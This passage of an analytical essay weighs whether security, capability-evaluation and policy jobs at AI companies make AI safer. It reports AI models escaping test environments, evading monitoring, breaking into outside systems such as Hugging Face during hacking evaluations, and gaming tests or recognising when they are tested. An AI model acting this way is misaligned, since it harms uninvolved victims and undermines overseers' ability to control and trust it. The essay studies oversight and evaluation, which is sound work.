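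*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably can't keep its weights safe from the companies whose computers it uses to run its models. Anthropic's security standard covers corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether Anthropic meets the standard depends partly on whether a cloud provider's staff count as "insiders", because the May revision excluded sophisticated insiders. Most people would take the word to mean Anthropic's own employees and contractors. On either reading, a security engineer at Anthropic controls only part of what protects the weights.

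By 2026 Anthropic was working towards stronger protection. It reports that it built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks, and ran work in them to measure the lost productivity. It has begun to put some of the controls into production, but it did less on physical security. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. But according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's current framework, the company cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

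People can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse in access control that lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the lapse exposed Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic took weeks to notice the problem, but contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

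### When the model is the intruder

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported a break-in. OpenAI then said that its own unreleased models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hundreds of agents had coordinated on a message board and broken into Hugging Face to do better on the test. This was one of the best-known security failures of 2026, none of which involved thieves. Hugging Face's chief executive called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"* (2026).

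*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Models had escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents aren't known to have hurt anyone. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even rare misbehaviour can produce many incidents. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs of one test, but Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model could complete them only by escaping. But some incidents did cause harm outside the companies. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

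Security staff therefore have to contain models as well as prevent theft. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has also asked outside testers to follow a set of practices, because the incidents it reported had happened on other organisations' systems. This work overlaps with preventing theft, since both involve controlling which machines and accounts can reach each other.

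The incidents slowed the race. Mills reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, and several company heads called for a slowdown. If containment had worked perfectly, they might have felt less pressure to act. Still, leaving security holes open to slow AI development would be reckless, because the victims are outsiders who had no say, and a more capable model might do irreversible damage. But an engineer who fixes the test environments also helps training resume, and should count that as part of the job's effect.

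### What a theft would do to the race

Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A theft could wipe out such a lead in a day.

The best argument that security work can make the race slower as well as safer is that a company has little reason to slow down if it expects its model weights to be stolen. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of a foreign rival and wants to spend four months making its model safer. If nobody steals the weights, it resumes development with a four-month lead. If the rival steals them at the start, the two are level, and the rival may be ahead by the time the company resumes.

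The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely and enough skill to build the next one. If the company kept working at full speed, it would probably pull ahead again. But in the meantime the thief could use the model without safeguards, including to speed up its own research. A criminal group isn't competing to build better models and might use the stolen one for attacks.

Rivals can also catch up in ways that weight security doesn't prevent, such as distillation, which requires only an account to collect a model's outputs. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which were starting to fall behind as a result. He thought this was one reason the American companies now felt able to slow down. He gave no figures, but if he's right, a safer lead has brought some restraint.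 Weight security would also matter more, because a developer that can no longer copy outputs has more reason to steal the model.

A rival could also learn how the model was built. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier method to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, and identifies 44 ways they could leak. Some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival that learned an important training method could use it in every later model, whereas stolen weights go out of date. Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, it would therefore preserve only part of its lead.

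### Training that waits for security

Anthropic's delay to training its next model runs from November until at least January. Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, because it wanted higher standards of both for its next generation of models. Deutscher reports that OpenAI took a similar step with its next flagship model.

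One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the announcement was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of training and planned to spend the next few weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would expose it if it were a sham. Nobody outside the company can settle this yet, but other evidence suggests that Anthropic has sacrificed product work for security. Starting in early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

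If the delay is real, then security staff at Anthropic are doing what the acceleration objection describes, because the next model starts training when they and their alignment colleagues have done enough. Lifland estimated, as noted earlier, that the whole delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If one more security engineer shortened the delay by 1 percent, dangerous capabilities would arrive about 36 minutes sooner, which is roughly the effect of an extra capabilities researcher over a year on the earlier estimate.

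A small benefit would make up for this. Assume again that a year of extra preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a theft of the next model would raise it by one point. The engineer then breaks even by reducing the chance of theft by about 0.007 percentage points, or 1 in 15,000. A good engineer can surely reduce it by more than that at a company whose chief executive considers its protection inadequate.

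The result changes if companies are willing to wait much longer. If inadequate security would delay dangerous capabilities by a year, and the engineer shortened that delay by 1 percent, the engineer would have to cut the chance of theft by a full percentage point. Few people could be confident of doing that. Laws might create this situation. Amodei wants the government to block new models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he prefers this to limiting the computing power companies use for research, because it rewards them for building safer technology. Under such a law, the work of security staff across the industry would allow training to go ahead. It would also have to satisfy an auditor, perhaps through simulated attacks,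 which Amodei suggests as a test.

### The commercial lead

Security also benefits a company commercially and, like a patent, can encourage development by making copying less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $14 billion if nobody copies it but $8 billion if a competitor does. With a 75 percent chance of copying, the company expects to earn $9.5 billion, which is less than the model costs, so it would do better not to build it. If security staff cut the chance to 10 percent, the company expects to earn $13.4 billion and goes ahead.

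I doubt that this effect is large for AI. It requires the thief to compete for the same customers, and an intelligence agency that steals a model is unlikely to do that. The companies have also spent enormous sums on models even though their own staff criticised their security, which suggests that fear of theft wasn't holding back much investment.

Security may also help a company win contracts, since a government won't put secrets into a system it considers leaky. But the best-known case of 2026 is poor evidence for this. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026). OpenAI presumably needed decent security to be considered, but it got this opening because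 Anthropic had refused the department's terms. An applicant who objects to military work should still ask whether the job involves preparing systems for classified use, because some security jobs probably do.

### Secrecy and whistleblowing

An employee who copies documents for a regulator can look like one who copies them for a spy. Insider-threat staff write rules to flag unusual access, but a flag doesn't show why someone opened a file. Investigators can ask, but they work for the company that a whistleblower wants to expose. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, described earlier, shows why colleagues might worry about this.

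Public trust in voluntary promises depends partly on leaks. The commenter who believed Anthropic's delay was real reasoned that an insider would reveal a fake one. If insider-threat staff make leaking too dangerous, outsiders lose one of their few ways to check what the company tells them.

Protecting weights needn't cause much of this trouble. Weights are very large files, and an employee can warn a senator about a dangerous model without copying them. Know-how is much harder to separate from what a whistleblower needs to describe, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A company that tries hard to protect it will restrict who can read which documents and who can talk to whom. Employees then learn less about what other teams are doing, and safety staff may not hear about a problem until late.

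Anthropic's answer is to guard against thieves while giving inspectors access. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law it proposes would require security for model weights, but also protections for whistleblowers, reports of serious security incidents within 15 days and at least one independent evaluator. Johnson reports that the company has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access. This makes the security team's job slightly harder, because each evaluator is another person a spy could approach. The access is still worth granting, since a few vetted outsiders add little risk to a company with thousands of employees. But the law doesn't exist yet, and a company can withdraw access that it granted voluntarily.

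### Power inside the company

Good security also leaves control of the most capable models with whoever runs the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data in August 2026, and that the company had no plan to sell. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models it trains in its normal research. Mills reports that some staff have discussed companies keeping their best models for internal use. If companies start doing this, a small group could have abilities that nobody else can match or inspect.

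Theft is a poor check on an AI company's power. A stolen model goes to an intelligence agency or a criminal gang, not to the public, so the model then has two unaccountable owners instead of one. The thief might deter the company's leaders from abusing their position, as nuclear-armed states deter each other, but only if it is powerful enough to threaten them and stable enough not to cause greater harm itself. Someone who thinks a single unchallenged company is the greatest danger could accept that gamble. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably rather rely on law and outside inspection.

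Security staff can also build controls that limit what executives can do. Anthropic has made a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really come from a particular set of weights. An inspector could use a tool like that to detect someone secretly swapping in an altered model. Records of who ran which agents, and with what protections, would also help. These controls restrain executives only if the executives can't switch them off, so an applicant who worries about concentrated power has reason to ask who outside management can see the records.

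### Whether security is good at any employer

80,000 Hours' guess that security work is beneficial whatever the company is like is mostly right, as is Barnes's related defence of listing these jobs at OpenAI. The guess is most likely to be wrong at a company that won't train a model until its security is good enough, because better security may end a delay that was doing some good. A careless company would train its next model anyway, so its security staff do little to enable training and mainly make theft less likely.

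It is uncertain how careful even the most careful companies are. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed training, but so far only by six weeks. That is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models that Amodei described. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". A security engineer at Anthropic is therefore unlikely to determine whether the company halts for long.

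Critics may reply that a leader will use the time it gains from security to get further ahead, not to work on safety. OpenAI's early history makes this a reasonable fear. But if the leader would go at full speed with or without good security, preventing theft still keeps its model away from a second reckless developer. Security does harm overall only if it makes the leader go faster than it would if its weights were easy to steal, and if the danger from that extra speed outweighs the danger from the thefts that security prevents.

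A leading company might go faster if its security is poor. If it expects a rival to steal each model soon after training, it may rush to use the model before the rival can, or to build the next one. Good security removes that reason to hurry. Nobody has measured whether executives think this way, but the argument that theft makes a race closer seems at least as plausible as the argument that security makes a leader complacent.

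A security engineer's tasks may matter more than which company employs them. Making the weights of existing models harder to steal prevents harm without starting a new training run. Getting an isolated training cluster ready ahead of schedule may prevent more theft, but it also brings the next model closer. An investigator who looks for foreign agents also protects the weights, but one who traces which employee spoke to a journalist is protecting the company's reputation, which 80,000 Hours' argument doesn't cover.

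## Whether capability tests restrain rushed releases or excuse them

A company can't tell how much security or misuse protection a model needs until evaluators work out how dangerous it is, so their results can delay a launch. But evaluators may also have to cut their work short to meet a launch date, and a hurried test that finds nothing dangerous gives executives a reason to go ahead.

### From a threat to a release decision

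Evaluators can't check directly whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, so they use substitutes. To test for help with biological weapons, they first describe the attacker, perhaps someone with a biology degree who wants to make a known virus, and list the steps at which such a person would probably fail, such as working out why a lab procedure keeps going wrong. They then write a proxy task, a safe, measurable exercise that needs the same skill, such as answering questions about failed experiments with harmless organisms. They put the same questions to human experts for comparison. In a more expensive test called an uplift trial, some volunteers work with the model and others without it, and the evaluators compare how far each group gets.

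Next, the evaluators have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. They use a version that doesn't refuse requests, give it tools such as a search engine, and allow it several attempts, because a determined attacker might have all of these. Finally, they compare the results with a threshold and report to the executives who decide on the release.

Most mistakes in capability testing make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators may overlook a route an attacker could take, leave out a useful tool, or stop after one attempt. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that tests therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A model that produces a working plan for an attack is clearly able to, but one that doesn't may just have been asked in the wrong way.

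Proxy tasks can also exaggerate the danger, because a model may answer every written question about lab work and still be unable to guide a novice through it. Anthropic's quick biology tests had this problem, as described earlier. But missing a danger is more serious, because other people could die, while exaggerating one usually wastes the company's time and money.

### How much a pass is worth

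Suppose that 20 percent of new models have a dangerous ability, and that tests wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. Thorough tests that catch 60 percent of the dangerous models would miss 80 of them and pass 760 harmless ones. So 80 of the 840 models that pass, or 9.5 percent, would be dangerous.

Now suppose the evaluators have to hurry and catch only 20 percent of the dangers. They miss 160 dangerous models and still pass 760 harmless ones, so 160 of 920 are dangerous, or 17 percent. In general, if the tests catch a share s of the dangers, then

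chance of danger after a pass = 0.2(1 − s) / (0.2(1 − s) + 0.76)

Passing the thorough tests halves the risk, but passing the rushed ones hardly changes it. Failing the rushed tests is also weaker evidence of danger, since half of the models that fail them are dangerous, compared with three quarters of those that fail the thorough tests. An executive who wants to launch therefore has a better excuse for ignoring a failed rushed test.

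Whether the rushed tests do any good depends on what the company would have done without them.

| Company's policy on untested models | Dangerous models released with no tests | With rushed tests | With thorough tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases them all | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Releases none | 0 | 160 | 80 |

Both rows assume that the company releases every model that passes. Even rushed tests keep 40 dangerous models off the market at a company that would otherwise have released everything, but at a company that would never release an untested model, the same tests let 160 dangerous models through, while also allowing the company to sell 760 harmless ones. Rushed tests do the most harm when executives treat a rushed pass like a thorough one. Executives who accepted no more than a 10 percent risk would release a model that passed the thorough tests, but they would ask for more time if it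 had passed only the rushed tests and they knew how weak those were.

### Testing to a launch date

The first well-known case of rushed testing at a frontier company was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and one person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI published the model's system card in August, three months after the release.

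In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. If that is typical, a test lasting a few days is closer to the 20 percent case than the 60 percent one.

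OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation is a reasonable defence of faster testing when the tests already exist, since software can run thousands of questions overnight. In 2025 it was a weaker defence for the open-ended exploration that finds unexpected abilities. It has become stronger now that Anthropic's automated system finds as many serious jailbreaks as its outside testers do.

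Companies have also published reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published one about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model wasn't at the frontier, so it didn't need one. A company that reports late may still have finished testing before release, but outsiders can't object to the results until customers are already using the model.

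The best-documented delays of 2026 were in outside review. METR, an independent evaluator, published its review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8. Its reviews of the August report, which covered models that existed by mid-July, came out in October and November. By then the company may well have been using a stronger model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a company can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public record still stops at the previous generation. Tests timed for a public launch would come too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

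### When results changed a company's plans

Test results have sometimes slowed companies down or led them to add protections. As described earlier, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because its tests were inconclusive. In July 2025, OpenAI also released ChatGPT agent under stronger protections, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

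In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively. Amodei says the company has strong biological safeguards because uplift trials produced worrying results and because it has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some not obvious to the public, left Anthropic little choice. Test results were therefore one influence among several on these decisions.

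Tests that went wrong also contributed to the training slowdowns described earlier. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking evaluations. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as they must for evaluators to measure what they can do, and an outside tester had misconfigured the environment, giving them internet access. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in a test where it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

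Whether the models would attack strangers mattered more than their scores, though nobody designed these tests to find that out. The incidents also show that evaluators can cause the harm they are looking for, so containment is part of their job.

In most of these cases, the company added protections or took more time, so an evaluator who hopes to change the terms of a release has precedents to point to. None of the cases shows a company abandoning a finished model because of a capability test.

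### What the published results support

In mid-2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' practices on the website AI Lab Watch, concluded that their evaluation reports mostly didn't support their safety claims. His main complaint was that the companies published results, many of them high, without explaining why those results meant a model was safe.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. On one, the model did so well that OpenAI said the test was becoming too easy to be informative. On the others, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed the model below its threshold for high risk, without saying what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for bioweapons but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds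 meant. Stein-Perlman was happier with Google DeepMind's hacking results. They were low enough to suggest that the model wasn't dangerous, although the company hadn't given its thresholds there either.

He also thought that poor elicitation was making the models look weaker than they were:

- On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model.
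- Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.
- On one set of Meta's hacking tests, performance rose from 5 percent to 100 percent when other researchers repeated them with better methods.

Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how large the typical error was. Meta also turned out to be right that its model wasn't dangerous, though its tests hadn't shown this. But errors this big could easily hide a dangerous ability. One reader suspected that the reports existed mainly to impress the public and shareholders, but conceded that outsiders can check many of the results on the public models.

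Bowen and colleagues want companies to test each model twice, once without protections and once with them. The first estimates what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do with the model, and the second estimates what an ordinary customer could do. Each test is misleading without the other, as their four combinations show.

| Without protections | With protections | What follows |
|---|---|---|
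| No dangerous ability found | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to sell, or even to let anyone download |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to sell, but the protections must improve before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous | Reliably refuses | May be safe to sell with restrictions, if the company guards the weights |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Needs stronger protections before any release |

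A company that reports only on the protected model can't distinguish the first row from the third, so it can't tell whether theft of the model would be a disaster. When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports, few gave results both with and without protections. OpenAI's card for its o1 model came closest to what they wanted. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often it refused or report results with protections on. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. Independent evaluators mostly tested the protected versions, possibly because companies wouldn't give them anything else.

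Publishing full results might help attackers, so Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies send the sensitive details to government bodies. This would take little extra work for a company that already runs both tests. An evaluator inside the company is well placed to ask for it, and a refusal would suggest that the company uses the tests to excuse releases rather than restrain them.

### Training a model until it passes

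A company that finds a problem before release will normally change the model and test it again. This serves the purpose of testing if the change removes the danger, but it may only teach the model to behave differently on the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

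Even thorough tests lose much of their value if developers can retest a model until it passes. Suppose evaluators test a dangerous model up to three times, and the developers' changes between tests make it no less dangerous. If each test has an independent 60 percent chance of catching the model, it fails all three only 22 percent of the time (0.6³). Nearly every harmless model passes at least once. A model that passes then has a 16 percent chance of being dangerous, almost as high as after the rushed tests.

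The same problem can affect the evidence evaluators use to interpret results. They often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something, but if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write what graders like. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists this among the training problems Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, along with training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

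A model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this as a limitation of its own case, which rests partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The company says its models may have more such capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping some tests hidden from the training teams and by reporting how many times a model failed before it passed. Only the company's own evaluators are likely to know that number. If they can't publish it, readers of the system card will see a pass and assume the model passed on its first try.

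### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports partly address Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations. The August 2026 report sets out its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, so a reader can see which ones the conclusion depends on. This openness has also exposed Anthropic to criticism from METR, which has repeatedly found weaknesses in the reports while agreeing that the risk was low.

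METR (2025) began with a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage human efforts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought had too few respondents and badly framed questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

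METR agreed with the report's conclusion but said it would probably have rejected it if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. So Anthropic was right about the risk when it released Opus 4.6, but it hadn't yet given enough evidence to show this.

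The August report got a similar reception. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

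This kind of reassurance doesn't last, because it depends on the models' limits, and each new model has fewer of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. If METR can no longer tell what a model can't do, it will lose its main reason for thinking the risk is low.

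On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

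"Less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but it was also the more convenient wording. Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and Cotra thought in early November that the company had already reached that rate. The employees who draft these reports choose such wording, so someone in that job could make the public version as frank as the private one if managers allowed it.

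For the October review, METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. METR had much more access for the November work, but did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, admitted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

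That reason may well be genuine, since an account of how AI speeds up research is also useful to rivals, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She thinks company claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that outsiders should therefore spend less effort checking them and more on producing new evidence.

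### Alfour's case against evaluation

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the whole project of evaluation does harm. He criticizes the outside evaluators, mainly METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

Alfour's most interesting argument is that when experts can't agree on whether a project will kill everyone, the people running it should have to prove that it won't. In 2023, leading experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely this was, when it might happen and how to prevent it. Evaluators reverse the burden of proof by assuming that a company may continue until someone shows that a particular model has dangerous abilities. They also take on the work of showing it, at the expense of taxpayers and donors. The UK institute itself says it can't establish that a system is safe. On this view, even an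 honest evaluator helps to excuse a release by accepting that outsiders must find the danger.

Alfour also argues that tests are of little use unless the law requires action when the results are bad. He said that no such law existed, and that he knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. He thinks evaluation takes money and talented people away from the campaign for such laws.

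His third argument is that the evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide who gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Insiders have told him they can't publicly oppose the companies without losing access. Staff also move between evaluators and companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably have disqualified METR from assessing Anthropic.

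These ties are a weakness, but they haven't produced flattering reviews. Gyges was writing in September 2026, before METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and its statement about acceleration less informative than it could have been. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, though, and Anthropic could offer less next time.

### The replies

Several readers thought Alfour had the relationship between tests and laws backwards. A legislature can't easily require companies to pass a test that nobody has invented. If evaluators have already developed the tests and shown they can run them, a law only has to require what companies already do voluntarily. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models depends on tests good enough to justify a block.

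One reader also pointed out that the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Texas have AI laws, and said that evaluators' work had often helped to pass them. The existence of these laws answers the claim that there is no regulation, but it doesn't settle Alfour's complaint that no law forced companies to act on bad results.

The same reader defended the evaluators on the burden of proof. In common-law countries, people may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, so those who want a restriction have to make the case for it. American drug law tightened in stages, and by 1962 it required evidence that new medicines were safe and effective. That requirement followed public outcry over a disaster and built on earlier regulation. Evaluators hope to reach a similar point with AI faster. Alfour could answer that a catastrophic AI might leave nobody to pass the next law. That is a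 good reason to regulate quickly, but it doesn't show that evaluation delays regulation.

Evaluators sometimes help lawmakers directly. METR had investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and its president described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. A campaigner could have warned the senators, but without the evidence from METR's investigation. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told them that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done.

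One reader thought Alfour had overstated his case but added an argument in support of it. A politician who knows little about AI may stop paying attention to the subject after learning that a certain model can't yet cause a catastrophe, and later wish someone had been more insistent. Evaluators like to think that nobody can regret hearing the facts from them, but an accurate result can mislead someone who doesn't know how quickly the next model will arrive. Evaluators could reduce this problem by always saying how long they expect a result to hold.

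### What carries over to company teams

Alfour's argument about the burden of proof is weaker against a company's own evaluators, because he wants companies to prove that their models are safe, and someone inside would have to assemble the proof. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 put the burden on the company for one kind of danger, by requiring more protection until the company had established that the model was well below the threshold. But the company also wrote the rule, chose the tests and judged the result, so it could decide that very little proof was enough.

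His argument about law also changes for evaluators inside a company. An outside evaluator without legal backing depends on publicity. A company evaluator can affect a release without any law if the company's safety framework ties the launch to test results, though these frameworks have become looser since 2023. The evaluator then relies on executives to follow that rule when it becomes expensive. At a company that would release the model whatever the tests found, the job comes closest to the excuse Alfour describes, unless it leads to published results that alarm people outside the company.

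Company evaluators are less independent than METR, since the company pays them and can reassign them. But nobody mistakes them for independent, so they can't give the false impression of outside scrutiny that Alfour objects to. They also see things that outsiders often don't, including the model without its safeguards, the failed attempts and how many days the tests really took.

Evaluators who must meet a launch date can best keep a pass from becoming an excuse for a rushed release by reporting how weak the tests were. Executives need to know whether a clean result leaves a 9.5 percent risk or a 17 percent risk, and only the people who ran the tests can give them even a rough estimate. At an interview, an applicant could ask whether evaluators have ever asked the company's leaders for more time and whether they got it. If evaluators have never asked, or have always been refused, the company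 is probably testing only as much as the launch date allows.

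## Whether policy staff change the rules or defend the company

An evaluator's warning is more likely to stop a release if a law requires the company to act on it. Policy staff can help pass such a law or help their employer avoid one.

Some policy staff run the company's safety framework and others deal with governments. A third group does governance research, for instance on how one country could check what AI models another is training.

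The legitimation objection applies most strongly to government work. A security engineer may make the company look responsible as a side effect of protecting something, but a lobbyist speaks for the company to the people who might restrain it. A lobbyist who convinces a senator that the company can regulate itself may well have done what the employer intended. Researchers are in between. Readers trust a research paper more than a press release, so a paper that managers have toned down can mislead them more.

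### How company frameworks became law

One argument for these jobs is that policy staff can tell legislators which rules would work, since few legislators know how a company tests a model or what it costs to protect the weights. 80,000 Hours has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about very large training runs. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

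Safety frameworks have had a more durable effect. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice contain similar requirements. The best evidence that policy staff can change the rules is that, within about two years, a document drafted by a few people at one company became the model for legal duties on two continents.

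However, SB 53 mostly leaves the content of the framework to the company, so the employee who revises it is partly deciding what the law requires of their employer. The company can change the framework as long as it publishes and justifies any important change. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic spends on computing power about every 13 minutes at the rate given earlier. The law is still an improvement, because previously no rule had been written specifically to make a company follow its own framework.

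A framework's wording can also matter in disputes its drafters may not have considered. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), a campaign group's case against letting federal law override state AI laws, points out that the companies' frameworks place most safety work in training and treat content filters as a thin last defence. If Congress banned states from regulating the "development" of AI, a company could argue that almost any rule about a model's behaviour regulated development and was therefore banned.

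### Conflicts of interest

80,000 Hours warns that governance staff help to shape the rules for their own employer and its rivals. This concern applies even when a company asks for regulation. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), former US diplomat James Andrew Lewis argues that a company benefits from regulation because it hinders competitors. Some members of Congress suspect the same of Anthropic.

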